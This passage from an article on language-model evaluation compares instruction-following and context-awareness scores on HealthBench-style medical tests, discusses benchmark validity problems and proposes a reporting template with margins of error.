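| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.719 | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.719 | 0.383 | 0.490 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.684 | 0.674 | 0.574 |
| Average of 18 models | 0.717 | 0.379 | 0.451 |

Of the 18 models, Gemma was the best at following instructions and GPT-6.1 Sol was the best at context awareness. On a test that combined only these two axes, GPT-6.1 Sol would come first if instruction following had less than about 48% of the weight, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would come first between 48% and 81%, and Gemma would come first above 81%.

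These results provide some evidence that instruction following and context awareness are distinct abilities. In 82 of the 148 pairs of models with different instruction-following scores (55%), the model that was better at following instructions was also better at context awareness. Unrelated abilities would give about 50%. However, only 41 of the 1,022 criteria concern instruction following, so much of the models' ranking on it could be noise, and noise also makes two abilities look less related than they are. Instruction following makes up about 4% of the criteria and context awareness about 16%, so the overall score depends very little on whether a model obeys instructions. That balance results from which criteria the physicians happened to write, and nobody chose it to reflect what users need.

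Training experiments provide stronger evidence that the two can diverge. *MedPsy* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on medical material and tested them on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations.

| Score out of 100 | 4B model, before | 4B model, after | 1.7B model, before | 1.7B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 42.0 | 58.0 | 28.3 | 54.3 |
| Context awareness | 25.4 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 48.0 |
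| Instruction following | 58.5 | 53.4 | 50.1 | 45.0 |

The overall scores rose by 16 and 26 points while both models became about 5 points worse at following instructions. A developer who needed answers in a fixed format would want to know this before switching to the trained version.

HealthBench also groups its conversations into seven themes, one of which is "context seeking". A theme score counts every criterion in those conversations, including accuracy and completeness, so the context-seeking score doesn't measure context seeking alone, despite its name. Before training, the larger model scored 43.0 on the context-seeking theme but only 25.4 on the context-awareness axis. To measure context awareness, testers should use the criteria for it, whatever the theme of the conversation.

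The prompt can also change what an axis measures. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses HealthBench's criteria into 29 general principles and adds the relevant ones to the prompt before the model answers. This is a reasonable way to get better answers, but if a principle tells the model to ask for missing information, a higher context-awareness score partly shows that the model follows that instruction. That score can't be compared with one from a model that had to notice the missing information by itself.

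A test can rank models consistently and still be invalid. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted criteria with a plain translation and found that the ranking of the 18 models hardly changed. But on identical answers, 17.7% of verdicts changed when the criteria were reworded, compared with 7.3% when the same criteria were graded again. In one conversation about chest pain, the translated criterion still required a Brazilian emergency number. All 54 answers failed it, although 48 of them correctly gave the Japanese number, 119. Models lost marks for adapting to where the user lived, and the ranking did not show this.

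### A reporting template

A report can avoid most of these problems with one short table. The table below continues the example of models A and B, with invented results for 400 stated constraints and 100 inferred requirements. The ± figures are 95% margins of error.

| What to report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated constraints met | 95% ± 2.1 | 85% ± 3.5 |
| Inferred requirements met | 40% ± 9.6 | 65% ± 9.3 |
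| The same requirements, met with no user information | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain | 14% | 50% |
| The same requirements, met when stated as instructions | 94% | 84% |
| Preferences correctly left out when they don't apply | 96% | 78% |
| Asks when a detail is missing | 4% | 45% |
| Asks when nothing is missing | 1% | 6% |
| Combined score, with 80% stated items | 84 ± 2.6 | 81 ± 3.4 |
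| Stated share at which the order changes | 71% | 71% |

The combined score is the least informative line. A leads by 3 points, but the margin of error is about 4 points, so the test doesn't establish which model is better overall. The separate differences are both clear, at 10 ± 4 points on stated constraints and 25 ± 13 on inferred requirements. The fifth line helps explain A's low score for inferred requirements. A can meet nearly all of them when someone states them, so its problem is finding or inferring what the user needs.

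Below the table, the report should give the exact model versions, the date, the complete prompts, the number of runs, who or what judged each line, and how often that judge agreed with people. If the users fall into groups, such as beginners and specialists, the inferred requirements need a separate line for each group.

Anyone reporting a score should also explain what its margin of error covers. An earlier ranking on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 58.97 ± 0.42. With 273 conversations, the choice of conversations alone would produce a margin of nearly 6 points, so the published margin probably covers only variation between runs. It indicates how close the score would be if the same test were repeated, but not how well the model would do on new conversations.

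If readers need a single number, its weights should depend on the intended use. A company whose software adds a format and a word limit to every request might reasonably give stated constraints 90% of the weight and choose model A. A tutoring service whose pupils rarely mention their age or level might give stated constraints only 40%, which would put model B ahead by 73 to 62.
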